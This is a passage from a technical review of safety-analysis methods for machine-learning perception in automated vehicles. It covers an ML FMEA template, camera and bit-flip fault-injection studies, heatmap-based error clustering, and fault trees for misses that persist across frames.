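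The recommended controls fit the failures least well in preprocessing. For poor handling of missing values, the paper recommends a standard cleaning procedure, which is reasonable as long as the procedure is right. For wrong scaling, it recommends automated feature engineering, in which software computes new quantities from the raw data, but the software would be using the wrongly scaled values. For inadequate feature engineering, it recommends documenting every transformation. Records help an engineer trace a mistake later, but they don't prevent or reveal it.

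The controls for model validation fit their failures better. If the test set does not represent the real world, the team should test with real-world data. If the test set derives from the training data, the team should collect an independent one. For overfitting, Schmitt and colleagues suggest either cross-validation or testing on data held back from training. In k-fold cross-validation, developers divide the data into k parts, train on all but one, test on the remaining part, and repeat until they have tested on every part.

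Cross-validation on driving data can easily leak neighbouring video frames between training and test data. If developers assign frames at random to five parts, the frames just before and just after a given frame both land in its part only 4% of the time (1/5 × 1/5). For the other 96% of frames, the training data contain at least one immediate neighbour. Developers can avoid this by assigning whole drives to the parts instead of single frames. The template would be more useful to a truck developer if its cross-validation entry included that condition.

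Other steps also have controls that only loosely address their causes. The paper's control for choosing the wrong algorithm is to optimise the training settings, but the team would still have the wrong algorithm. At the online event, Schmitt recommended checking that the team understands the problem, documenting the characteristics of the data, and comparing several models. These are better controls. Schmitt added that the template sometimes has five to seven controls for one cause, so the paper's single suggestions understate what the template offers. At least one of the paper's own controls is direct. It prevents a model from learning something wrong on the road by not letting it learn there.

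### One row from cause to action

Eight of the template's twelve columns come unchanged from an ordinary process FMEA: guide words, effect on the vehicle or customer, severity, occurrence, detection, risk priority number, recommended actions and owner. Schmitt and colleagues adapted and filled in the other four, which hold the pipeline step, the failure mode, its causes, and current best practice.

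In the row below, the first five entries follow the template and the rest are illustrative. Suppose a truck's older cameras produce pixel values from 0 to 255 and a newer camera produces values from 0 to 4,095. The preprocessing code divides all of them by 255, so the newer camera's images enter training with values up to 16 times too high.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pipeline step | Preprocess data |
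| Guide word | Incorrect |
| Failure mode | Insufficient data preprocessing |
| Cause | Incorrect normalization or scaling |
| Current best practice | Automate feature engineering |
| Effect | The network misses a pedestrian and the truck does not brake |
| Severity | 10 |
| Occurrence | 6 |
| Detection | 7 |
| Risk priority number | 10 × 6 × 7 = 420 |
| Recommended action | Check for each camera that scaled values lie between 0 and 1, and stop training if they do not |
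| Owner | Head of data processing |

With the check in place, the team might lower the detection rating to 2, which reduces the risk priority number to 120. The row's Action Priority would stay High, because at this severity and occurrence a better detection rating doesn't change it. To lower the priority, the team would have to make the mistake less likely, for example by having the code read each camera's range from its settings. Schmitt and colleagues cite the joint handbook but still use the older risk priority number.

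The failure mode in this row is poorly worded. The paper's example rows use "insufficient data preprocessing" for the guide words "missing", "incorrect" and "too little", but wrong scaling is a mistake in the preprocessing, not a shortage of it. The owner would know what to look for if the failure mode were "images scaled by the wrong factor".

The paper is also unclear about the columns. Its comparison with an ordinary process FMEA matches the causes column to the effects column. This is probably a mistake, since the template has a separate column for effects and Schmitt spoke of the cause column at the event. The heading of the failure mode column refers to failures of the model, but "insufficient data preprocessing" is a failure of a pipeline step. A team using the template should distinguish three events: the code scales the images wrongly, the trained network misses a pedestrian, and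 the truck does not brake.

### What the ratings leave out

Schmitt explained that severity ratings come from the FMEA of the whole system, while occurrence ratings come from lower levels of the analysis. In a factory that makes thousands of welds a day, engineers soon know how often a weld fails. If a team retrains its network once a month and sees no scaling mistakes in a year, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the mistake affects fewer than about 22% of runs. Teams have better data for steps that handle many items, because they can count lost messages, corrupt files or wrong labels.

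Even a well-founded occurrence rating leaves a larger question open, which is how much the process failure harms the network. Let m₀ be the share of pedestrians that the network misses when the step goes well, m₁ the share it misses when the step has failed, and p the probability that the step fails and nobody notices. The expected miss rate is then

m₀ + p × (m₁ − m₀)

The occurrence and detection ratings together give a rough estimate of p, but no column contains the difference m₁ − m₀. The severity rating does not provide this difference, because it describes how bad a missed pedestrian is and is 10 for every row that can lead to one.

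Suppose two process failures each have a one in ten chance of going unnoticed. One raises the miss rate from 0.1% to 0.11%, and the other raises it from 0.1% to 1.1%. The second adds a hundred times as much to the expected miss rate, yet both could have identical ratings. An analyst cannot easily guess this difference from the size of the process failure. If labellers overlook 2% of pedestrians at random, the network's performance may barely change, since it still has the other 98% to learn from. But the network may learn to ignore people half hidden by parked vehicles if the overlooked 2% are all the people in that position.

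Someone at the online event asked how to judge whether the controls are rigorous enough. Seifert said that the necessary rigour has to come from the system level, not from the FMEA, and gave an invented example of a thousand images that must all be correct in a system with a target of ten failures in a billion hours. Seifert suggested that a team could derive targets for the images from the system target, but did not calculate them. ISO 26262 uses that figure for random hardware faults, and there is no accepted way to convert wrongly labelled images into failures per hour.

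### Process or product

Process FMEA works well in manufacturing partly because engineers understand how the process affects the product. They know, for example, how welding current affects the strength of a joint, and they can pull a sample apart to check. Developers have no comparable knowledge of how training affects a neural network. Two training runs that follow the same procedure but start from different random weights can produce networks with the same average score but different errors. A sound training process therefore makes a good network more likely but does not guarantee one. Process analysis also reveals little about how the vehicle responds to a wrong output, so it cannot replace the methods that start from missed or misplaced objects.

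The main advantage of a process FMEA is that its results last. Each retraining changes the weights, so findings about one network may not apply to the next, whereas a corrected labelling instruction or scaling check benefits every later version. Process analysis can also correct a hasty diagnosis. Krzysztof Pennar, a safety engineer at Torc, described analyses that respond to an error by calling for better training data, when the team may already have the right images and the real cause may be systematic labelling errors.

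This example shows a gap in the 2025 pipeline, which has no separate labelling step. The paper mentions label cleaning under preprocessing, with a healthcare example, but does not list wrong labels as a failure. That is a serious omission for a detector that learns from boxes drawn by people.

In response to the general objection, Schmitt and colleagues say they never meant the ML FMEA to be a stand-alone tool. It belongs in a safety case, the structured argument that a product is safe enough. At the event, Pennar divided the evidence for an AI component into two parts: tests in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads, which show how the component behaves, and the ML FMEA, which supports the claim that a sound process produced it. The speakers also stressed that a team must first carry out the usual hazard and risk analysis, and one said a safety assessor would not be happy with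 the table alone.

That reply is fair, so the missing difference m₁ − m₀ has to come from tests. The reply is also hard to reconcile with some of the paper's larger claims. Schmitt and colleagues write that the method can address "many if not all" of the activities in the most widely followed standards for autonomous vehicles, and that the completed template can support a claim of the highest rigour. A completed template shows that a team considered each failure and named a control, but an assessor would still need evidence that the team applied the controls and that they worked.

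### The follow-up in 2026

The 2025 paper is conceptual and leaves a proof of concept to future work. At the online event, Schmitt reported that Torc had been applying the method to one of its models for several months. The company was also forming a group of organisations to compare experiences, and had put the template on GitHub for anyone to use and change.

In April 2026, Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues published the promised follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action*, which adds two stages to the pipeline. "Step Zero" covers defining the problem and analysing the hazards of the whole system, which the speakers had described as a precondition for the method. A new step 5 closes the gap in labelling. It covers the construction of ground truth (the labels or other reference answers) and of reward signals (the scores that guide a system that learns by trial and error). The paper illustrates both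 additions with applications to an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot.

The paper also introduces severity, occurrence and detection criteria for machine learning, because the traditional ones proved ambiguous in use. Clearer criteria should help different teams rate the same failure the same way, but a team that retrains twelve times a year still has only twelve runs from which to estimate occurrence. The paper maps the method's documents to the requirements of five standards documents, including ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/IEC TR 5469.

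The abstract calls the method "proven" and mentions safety benefits, but it gives no figures on insufficiencies found or on errors before and after a process change. So far, the reports of its use come from its developers. A comparison of two teams on the same pipeline, one using the template and the other its normal checks, would be more informative, especially if someone first planted known errors in the data.

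## Finding failures and their causes by experiment

Engineers can also test a finished system by fault injection, in which they deliberately corrupt an image, a stored number or a command and compare the result with an undisturbed run. Experiments like these can supply test results for the safety analysis in clause 13 of ISO/PAS 8800. Researchers developed several of the methods in 2019 and 2020 through experiments on damaged cameras, corrupted driving software and images that networks got wrong.

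### Damaged cameras

Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, began with an ordinary FMEA of a car's front camera. They divided the camera into five components: the lens, the body, the colour filter over the sensor, the image sensor, and the processor that turns raw sensor data into a picture. For each component they listed failures, their causes, and their effects on the camera's output, which were either an altered image or no image. They then searched the literature for failures they had missed.

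The list has 26 entries. Some are mechanical, such as a broken lens or water in the camera body, and others are electronic, such as dead pixels or a processor that no longer removes noise. A few, including raindrops on the lens and sun flare, can occur when nothing in the camera is broken. Under ISO 21448, these would be triggering conditions.

Ceccarelli and Secci found no data to support risk ratings, so they measured the failures' effects instead. They wrote software that imitates 15 of the failures in 130 versions and applied it to street scenes from KITTI, a public dataset recorded in Karlsruhe. They then ran six published detectors on the altered images to find cars. Four of the detectors use one camera, and the other two use a stereo pair, for which the researchers altered only one camera's images.

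They also fed 17 of the 130 versions to a simulated car. A neural network steered it using only the front camera, by marking five points in the image for the car to pass through. The car drove through a town with 50 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians, making 150 trips with each version and 150 with clean images, 2,700 in all. Each failure lasted the whole trip. A trip counted as failed if the car hit something or ran out of time.

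| Failure | Average precision of the detectors | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% to 90% | 4 collisions in 150 trips |
| Dead pixels | At most about 4 points lower | 5 collisions with one dead pixel |
| Dark bands | At most about 4 points lower | 6 collisions |
| Scratched lens | Little change for most scratches, 60% at worst | Among the five worst |
| Strong blur | 60% or less | Among the five worst |
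| Colour fringes around objects | 7% to 34% with one camera | Not among the five worst |
| Loss of colour | Below 10% with one camera | Not among the five worst |

The other three of the five worst failures were a black image, heavy noise and condensation. Most collisions happened in turns. The car completed some trips on straight roads even with a black image, because it kept going and nothing was in the way. In other trips it stopped for a vehicle and never set off again. An FMEA should list that effect separately, since a stationary car in town usually does less harm than a collision. The differences between four, five and six collisions are too small to rank the mildest failures.

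The detectors and the driving network had different weaknesses. Most scratches hardly affected the detectors, but the one scratch pattern tested on the driving network was among the worst failures in that test. Loss of colour severely degraded the single-camera detectors but harmed the driving less. Training may explain part of the difference, because only the driving network had been trained on images with altered colours. A team therefore cannot copy the effects of a camera failure from another project's FMEA, and should repeat the test after retraining.

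The stereo detectors need both images, and a large change in brightness in one of them severely reduced detection. In a fault tree, the two cameras therefore belong under an OR gate for this failure, rather than the AND gate used for redundant components. Flare did less damage to the stereo detectors than to the others, probably because the undamaged image helped.

When one image had colour fringes, one stereo detector's average precision fell from 90% to 58% for boxes on the image and from 71% to 1% for boxes in three-dimensional space. The detector still found many cars but put nearly all of them in the wrong place. The analysis should therefore list colour fringes as a cause of misplaced objects as well as missed ones.

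These experiments help with the effect column but not with occurrence, since they don't measure how often a lens fogs up or a sensor loses pixels. Their results also depend on how well the software imitates each failure. The five versions of rain are transparent pictures laid over the photograph, whereas real drops run down the glass and distort the view behind them. Ceccarelli and Secci left out heat, salt water and sand because these can alter an image in too many ways to simulate with a single effect.

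### Bit flips in the driving computer

The computer that runs the network can also have hardware faults. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues from the University of Illinois and NVIDIA built DriveFI, a tool that injects these faults into driving systems. They used it on two complete systems running in simulators, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo.

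In the hardware test, DriveFI flipped one or two random bits in the results of calculations on the graphics processor. The researchers did not inject faults into memory or caches because they assumed that error-correcting codes protect them. They ran DriveAV 2,400 times in three motorway scenarios, with one fault per run. In 1.9% of runs the fault changed the steering, throttle or brake commands without any warning, and in 7.35% the software crashed or froze. No run ended in a safety violation.

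Earlier studies of individual perception networks found that up to 20% of injected faults corrupted the output. Jha and colleagues attribute the better result to the rest of the system, where new sensor data soon replace a wrong output, the software combines several sensors and tracks objects over time, and the controller smooths sudden changes in commands. Some wrong classifications lasted for eight frames, about a second at the test's 7.5 frames per second, without changing the car's behaviour.

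These results can provide numbers for a fault tree. With no violation in 2,400 runs, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about one fault in 800 is dangerous in such traffic. If the processor suffered 1,000 such faults in a billion hours, silent errors would cause at most 1.25 dangerous events, below a target of ten. But there would also be about 74 crashes or freezes, so the car would need a backup computer. Jha and colleagues expect backup systems to handle these cases but did not test one.

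### How DriveFI chooses its faults

A random fault rarely occurs at the moment when it could do most harm. To find those moments, Jha and colleagues corrupted the outputs of Apollo's software modules directly. They defined 41 types of fault, each of which sets one output to a particular wrong value, such as full throttle, double the measured speed or an obstacle that disappears. Each scenario has 2,400 scenes, one per camera frame, which gives

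41 × 2,400 = 98,400 candidate faults

for a single scenario. At nine minutes per simulation, trying them all would take 615 days.

DriveFI therefore predicts the outcome of each fault before simulating any of them. Its measure of safety is

δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. The car is safe while δ is positive. The search has five steps:

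1. Run the scenario without faults and record the variables.
2. Train a Bayesian network on normal runs and on runs with random faults. Its arrows follow the flow of data through the driving software and over three successive time steps.
3. For each scene and fault type, set the affected variable to its wrong value and delete the arrows leading into it. Keep the recorded values of all variables that the fault cannot influence.
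4. Calculate the most likely speed, heading and steering angle one time step later, and from these the new stopping distance.
5. Select the fault if δ was positive before it and is zero or negative afterwards.

Deleting the arrows in step 3 prevents a false inference. In normal driving, full throttle usually means the road ahead is clear. If an injected full throttle were entered as an ordinary observation, the network would assign a high probability to a clear road and underestimate the danger.

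One of the paper's examples shows how the same throttle fault can be harmless at one moment and critical the next. A car is travelling at 33.5 m/s on a motorway when another vehicle moves into its lane, and δ falls from 20 metres to 2. If the car brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 140 metres to stop, and an extra 0.24 m/s of speed would use up the remaining 2 metres. To gain that speed in one time step of 0.13 seconds, the car has to accelerate at 1.8 m/s², which is easy. Before the other vehicle moved over, the car would have had to gain 2.3 m/s in the same time, which requires about 17 m/s² and is beyond an ordinary car.

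DriveFI took less than four hours to select 561 faults from three urban scenarios. Simulating them took another 54 hours, and 460 (82%) led to hazards. Jha and colleagues counted it as a hazard if the car came within a metre of the nearest obstacle in its path or moved more than 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane. In runs with the selected faults, the median closest distance was 0.32 metres, compared with 11.19 metres in normal runs.

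The 460 faults occurred in 68 of the 7,200 scenes. Typically, the software had just registered a pedestrian, the car had just begun to brake, or the car was in a bend with no vehicle ahead to follow. DriveFI selected no faults in a scenario with no other vehicle in the car's lane. The throttle was the most frequently selected output, with 24% of the faults. Another 15% affected the class the software assigned to an obstacle after combining sensor data, and none affected the class reported by the camera alone. An FMEA team could use a list of such faults and scenes to decide which pairs of failure mode and driving situation should have their own rows.

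By comparison, 5,000 random injections over several weeks produced no hazards. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the random experiments apparently included the bit flips on the motorway, and others used random values instead of extreme ones. If all 5,000 had been drawn at random from the same three lists of candidates, about eight should have been among the 460 dangerous faults. The reported speed-up of 3,690 times is also too high, because it compares the time to simulate one full list with the time to select faults from three, and leaves out the 54 hours of simulation. Correcting both gives a factor of about 760, which is still a large saving.

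The 82% is the share of selected faults that proved dangerous, so it does not measure how many dangerous faults DriveFI rejected. A team could estimate that number by simulating a random sample of the rejected faults, but the sample would have to be large. Even if none of 1,000 sampled faults caused a hazard, 0.3% of the rejected faults could still be dangerous, or almost 900 of the roughly 295,000 candidates.

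The results also don't show how likely the faults are to occur. The hardware test suggests that a bit flip rarely produces a dangerous command. A missed obstacle affects the car the same way a deleted one does, so the 68 scenes are also useful for studying functional insufficiencies. But the search covers only the 41 fault types the researchers defined, each affecting one output in one frame. It would not find two outputs that are slightly wrong at the same time, or a position estimate that drifts.

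Jha and colleagues also kept faults active for 10 to 100 consecutive frames. When they corrupted the lane type this way, in 43% of cases Apollo came closer to an obstacle or strayed farther from the lane centre than in any normal run. DriveAV tolerated missing lanes and missing obstacles much better. The researchers attribute this partly to a separate neural network that detects free road surface, which gives the car a second source of information when the object list is wrong.

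### Grouping errors by heatmap

Fault injection starts with a known cause and looks for its effects, but developers often have thousands of wrong outputs from a test and don't know what caused them. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, working with IEE, a supplier of systems that monitor people inside the car. One of IEE's networks classifies the driver's gaze into eight directions. It was right for 96% of the test images, but the remaining 5,371 errors were too many for engineers to compare by eye.

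The method, called HUDD, sorts the errors into groups that probably share a cause. For each misclassified image, it calculates a heatmap, a table of scores for how much each neuron contributed to the output. It starts with the score of the class the network chose and distributes that score backward through the layers in proportion to each neuron's contribution. For example, if two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with a score of 0.8, they receive 0.6 and 0.2.

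HUDD then measures the difference between two heatmaps as the Euclidean distance between their corresponding scores. Comparing every pair of 5,371 images takes about 14.4 million comparisons per layer. Each image begins as its own group, and HUDD repeatedly merges the two groups whose union stays most uniform. It picks the number of groups beyond which further division brings little improvement, and uses the layer with the most uniform groups.

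The gaze errors formed 16 groups. If engineers look at five images from each, they examine 80 images, or 1.5% of the errors. They have to find what the images have in common themselves. Fahmy and colleagues describe groups like these:

| What the images share | Probable reason for the errors | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze near the boundary between two directions | Too few such images in training | Add images and retrain |
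| Eye looking straight ahead | None of the eight classes covers it | Add a class |
| Closed eye | No class for it | Add a class |
| Pupil barely visible because of an unlikely head position | Limited control over the simulator | Improve the simulator |

The missing classes are a gap in the requirements, which ISO/PAS 8800 includes among the sources of insufficiency. Adding more images with the existing eight labels would not close this gap. Fahmy and colleagues use "root cause" for what the images share, which is usually a triggering condition in ISO 21448 terms. The second column gives the root cause in the development process, which engineers have to infer.

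To check whether the groups made sense, the researchers used images from simulators, which record the head angle, lighting and other settings of every image. They listed in advance the values likely to cause errors, such as a gaze angle on the boundary between two classes. A group counted as explained if its images had similar values for one of these settings and those values were close to a listed one. The share of groups explained was 87% for the gaze network, 88% for a network that classifies head position and 57% for one that detects closed eyes.

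The two unexplained head-position groups are perhaps the most interesting result. Their images showed white teeth, which were not visible in the training images. The evaluation counted these groups as failures because teeth were not on the list, although an FMEA team would want to find such an unexpected condition. Teeth may not have caused the errors, since visible teeth might coincide with something else, such as a particular head angle. Engineers could test this by generating the same faces with the mouth closed and checking whether the network's output changed.

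HUDD also helps select images for retraining by searching a large collection of unlabelled images for those most similar to the groups. People then label only the images it selects. Retraining raised accuracy on all six networks in the study, by 0.28 to 30.24 percentage points. Accuracy rose most for a network that locates points on a face, from 45.0% to 75.2%, but retraining with the same number of randomly chosen new images raised it to 73.8%. Across the six networks, HUDD beat the better of two simpler methods by only 0.3 to 2.1 points.

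Most of the improvement therefore came from having more images. Even the small lead may be partly an artefact, because the researchers chose images that resembled errors in the test set and then measured accuracy on the same test set. For a safety analysis, the short list of conditions is more useful than the extra accuracy.

### Faster grouping and readable rules

HUDD needs access to the inside of the network, which a car maker may not have if it buys the network from a supplier. SAFE, the method in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022), avoids the need for this access by grouping images according to their appearance. A separate network, trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, converts each image into a list of numbers, and SAFE finds dense clusters among these lists. In the slowest case SAFE took 3.5 minutes, compared with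 65 for HUDD. For the gaze network, its groups covered 92% of the difficult values listed in advance, compared with 71% for HUDD.

SAFE's disadvantage is that it ignores how the network under test reached its output. The network may have failed on similar-looking images for different reasons. Heatmaps provide at least some evidence of what influenced the output.

Both methods depend on people recognising what a group has in common. Attaoui and colleagues tested this with 19 doctoral students, who identified the right feature in 89% of cases when they saw five images and in 74% when they saw fifteen. The difference could be due to chance, but the larger sets may also have contained more images that did not belong. The students chose from a list that included the right answer, so their task was easier than that of an engineer who has to think of the cause without a list.

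In a follow-up, *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023), Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues deliberately introduced causes of failure, such as poor lighting or a wrongly configured camera, and compared 99 versions of the grouping procedure. With the best versions, an average of 94.3% of the images in a group had the same cause, and the groups captured 96.7% of the causes. These versions also worked for causes behind fewer than 10% of the errors. The results are good, but the planted causes are probably more distinct than the mixture of weaknesses in an ordinary network.

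*Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) presents SEDE, which automates part of the interpretation. A search algorithm generates simulated images that resemble a group of errors, including some that the network gets wrong and some that it gets right. A second algorithm then looks for simulator settings that distinguish the images the network gets wrong from those it gets right. This produces a rule that engineers can read, for example that errors occur when the driver's head is turned by more than 60 degrees and the light comes from above 45 degrees.

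The researchers tested each rule by generating 500 new images that matched it. For 25 of 26 groups, the network was significantly less accurate on these images than on random ones. In the most extreme case for head position, accuracy was 6.2%, compared with 87.0% on random images.

A rule like this can help with the occurrence rating, because a team can estimate how often its conditions apply. If drivers met the conditions of that rule 0.5% of the time, the network would give a wrong output in

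0.005 × (1 − 0.062) ≈ 0.47%

of all images for this reason alone. The estimate is only as good as the simulator, which also limits the rules that SEDE can find. The researchers set aside one group for which SEDE found no failing images, possibly because its images showed people wearing jewellery and the simulator cannot generate any.

Generating new images is a stronger test than grouping old ones because it shows that errors become more common under the stated conditions. It doesn't show which gap in the training data caused them. Retraining with images that matched the rules raised accuracy by 4.5 to 18.7 points, and by 6 to 10 points more than the best alternative. But Fahmy and colleagues added images for all the rules at once, so the improvement can't be traced to any single gap.

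## Fault trees for errors that matter only when they persist

SEDE's rules help a team estimate how often a network gets an image wrong. That rate cannot be used directly in a fault tree, because a single wrong image rarely endangers anyone. Sensors deliver ten or more frames a second, and a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame usually finds the person in the next, so the braking hardly changes. If it misses the person for two seconds, the car may no longer be able to stop in time. The event in the tree should therefore be a series of misses, and its probability depends on how strongly each miss is linked to the one before.

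### How long misses last

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the person in five given frames in a row is 0.05⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷. But misses often share a cause. If all of them come from glare that lasts much longer than five frames, the probability approaches 5%. With m for the overall miss rate and q for the probability that another miss follows a miss, the probability of five in a row is m × q⁴:

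| Probability that a miss follows a miss | Probability of five misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0.00003% |
| 50% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 3.3% |
| 99% | 4.8% |

The average miss rate is 5% in every row, so readers of a test report that gives only the average cannot tell the rows apart. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) uses a similar model for tracking. It gives each object a hidden state, detectable or not, that tends to carry over from one frame to the next. Independent misses are a special case of this model.

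Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how much the length of gaps in detection matters. They connected the Apollo driving software to a simulator, replaced its perception with a list of the true objects, and deleted the vehicle ahead from the list at random intervals. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate until that rate reached about 75%, and further detections made no difference. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect. With short enough gaps, Apollo could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate.

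In a second experiment, Apollo received a jaywalking pedestrian's position in every frame, but the researchers made it randomly lose track of earlier positions. As the probability of a loss neared 0.5, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it did not predict that their paths would cross and did not brake. The Uber car in Tempe had failed in a similar way. Frequent short losses had been the easier kind to handle when Apollo was following another vehicle, because that vehicle was always in its path. The dangerous pattern of losses depends on the scene, so an analyst has to work it out for each one.

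Persistent errors can also be harder for the car to detect. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) tested software that checks whether reported positions are plausible. In one test, the software detected more than 95% of brief position errors above 0.4 metres, but became less reliable as errors persisted over several frames.

An ordinary fault tree cannot conveniently represent such patterns. If a collision requires misses in at least 19 of 150 frames, a k-out-of-N gate can express the condition, but the tree then has about 5 × 10²³ minimal cut sets. The usual formula for the gate also assumes that misses in different frames are independent. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and the supplier Denso instead treat the whole pattern as a single event.

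### Misperception patterns in a 2021 safety case

The idea first appeared in a template for safety cases. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) defines a hazardous misperception pattern as a type of scene in which a wrong reaction by the car leads to a crash, paired with the set of error sequences that would cause that reaction.

In one example, a car travels at 40 km/h towards a stopped car. A neural network detects objects in ten lidar frames a second, and a tracker remembers each object until the network has missed it nine times in a row. The shortest dangerous interruption of braking, calculated from physics and simulation, lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames. The network therefore has to miss the stopped car at least 9 + 5 = 14 times during the approach, which lasts at most 55 frames.

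They then measured the miss rate on the KITTI dataset and calculated the probability of 14 or more misses as if frames were independent. To allow for the limited number of test frames, they used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper end of the interval | 6.7% | 11.0% |
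| Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

Weighting each kind of scene by how common it is gives about one dangerous approach in 10,000. Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car every 500 metres, which makes one dangerous approach per 5,000 kilometres. Crowded scenes contribute 89% of the total because the test had only 67 crowded frames, even though the network missed slightly fewer cars in them. A team with these results should collect more crowded frames before changing the network.

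The calculation is also very sensitive to the miss rate. Using the measured 5.2% instead of 6.7% lowers the probability for ordinary scenes to about 6 × 10⁻⁷, roughly a nineteenth of the earlier value.

The weakest assumption is that misses in different frames are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for unusual cars, which the network is likely to miss in every frame. If the network never recognises one stopped car in 1,000, the average miss rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, but at least one approach in 1,000 becomes dangerous, ten times the total they calculated. The average miss rate alone does little to limit how many approaches could be dangerous. At 5.2%, the network misses the car 2.9 times per approach on average, and if those misses came in groups of 14, about one approach in five would be dangerous.

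In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) reused the stopped-car case with a camera network but dropped the time pattern, counting every missed car in the region ahead as a crash. Their 23% miss rate led to an upper limit of 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per frame, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ in the original. Much of that difference comes from dropping the pattern, though the network and the images also differ. Salvi and colleagues call their assumption conservative, but a rate per frame is not necessarily an upper limit for a whole approach. If each frame had an independent 23% chance of a miss, about 38% of 55-frame approaches would contain 14 or more misses.

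### The terms of STEAM

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) extends the idea from perception to the whole driving system. STEAM (the SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model) adds timing to the causal chain of ISO 21448. MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors) is the method for applying STEAM. SAE published the paper in April 2024.

| Term | Meaning | Example for a car approaching a stopped car |
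|---|---|---|
| Hazardous behaviour pattern | The size and timing of departures from the intended behaviour that are hazardous in a given scene | No braking for at least 1.97 seconds in total |
| Hazardous error sequence | One particular series of errors in an element that causes hazardous behaviour | The detector misses the car in frames 100 to 145 |
| Hazardous error pattern | A description that covers a whole class of such sequences | The detector misses the car in at least 19 of 150 frames |

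A series of errors in one component usually leads to a series of errors in the next. For example, a series of misses in the detector can cause a series of wrong predictions, which causes a series of wrong plans and finally the hazardous behaviour.

STEAM also sorts the conditions of a scene by what they affect. Road friction affects whether a failure to brake leads to a crash, but a camera does not register it. The colour of the stopped car affects the image but not the crash physics. The presence of the stopped car affects both. Analysts can therefore start with a small model of only the conditions relevant to a crash, and add colour, fog and scenery when they analyse the sensors.

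### Which interruptions of braking are dangerous

In the MoSAFE case study, a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary car 117.5 metres ahead. It should brake gently, at 1 m/s², and stop 5 metres behind the other car after 15 seconds. The model of the driving software is a simple rule. At speed v and distance d, the car needs a deceleration of

v² / (2 × (d − 5))

and it brakes at that rate, up to a maximum of 8 m/s². If it lost time earlier, the rule automatically makes it brake harder.

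The analysts then interrupt the braking, using a switch in the model that turns it off during any chosen 0.1-second intervals. During these intervals, the car accelerates at 1 m/s² unless it is already at full speed. The effect depends heavily on timing. Two interruptions totalling 4 seconds led to an impact at 6 m/s, but a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment led to the same impact speed.

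There are far too many combinations of interruptions to simulate, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima rely on a theorem that several interruptions can always be replaced by one that leads to a faster impact. They leave the proof out of the paper. With the theorem, an analyst only needs to find the shortest single interruption that causes a given impact speed.

If the interruption begins at speed v and lasts τ seconds, the car starts v²/2 + 5 metres from the obstacle, travels vτ + τ²/2 metres without braking, and then needs (v + τ)²/16 metres to stop at full braking. In the mildest collision, the cars just touch, which happens when the last two distances add up to the first. The smallest τ for which this happens is 1.97 seconds, at a starting speed of 2.5 m/s. The car is therefore most vulnerable near the end of the approach, at walking pace or a little faster, about 8 metres from the obstacle.

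| Total time without braking | Worst possible impact speed | Worst severity class |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| More than 3.57 s | 15 m/s | S3 |

ISO 26262 rates severity from S0 to S3. Czarnecki and Kuwajima took the boundaries between these ratings from crash statistics for belted front-seat occupants of the striking car. A team could not use these boundaries for pedestrians, because an impact at 5.3 m/s (19 km/h) could badly hurt a pedestrian.

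At ten time steps a second, the first row means that no collision is possible if the braking fails in fewer than 19 of the 150 steps. The hazardous behaviour pattern is therefore 19 or more failed steps. This pattern is deliberately too broad, since many ways of spreading 19 interruptions over 15 seconds are harmless.

### Working backward to the detector

The next step uses weakest preconditions, a technique that Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1975 for proving programs correct. The weakest precondition of a result is the broadest condition on a program's input that guarantees that result. MoSAFE uses the technique to find the inputs that lead to a dangerous result instead of a correct one.

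The analysis starts at the brake command and moves back one component at a time. The braking rule stops braking in every step in which the tracker reports no car ahead, and it brakes as intended in all other steps. Nineteen interruptions therefore require exactly 19 steps without a tracked car.

The tracker is harder because it bridges short gaps. An exact description of the detector misses that make it lose the car for 19 steps would be complicated. Czarnecki and Kuwajima use a simpler condition that is certain to include them all. The tracker never adds a miss of its own, so the detector must have missed the car at least 19 times. The resulting fault tree has a pattern in time at each node:

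- Top event: no braking in at least 19 of 150 steps
  - Cause: the tracker reports no car in at least 19 of 150 steps
    - Necessary condition: the detector misses the car in at least 19 of 150 frames

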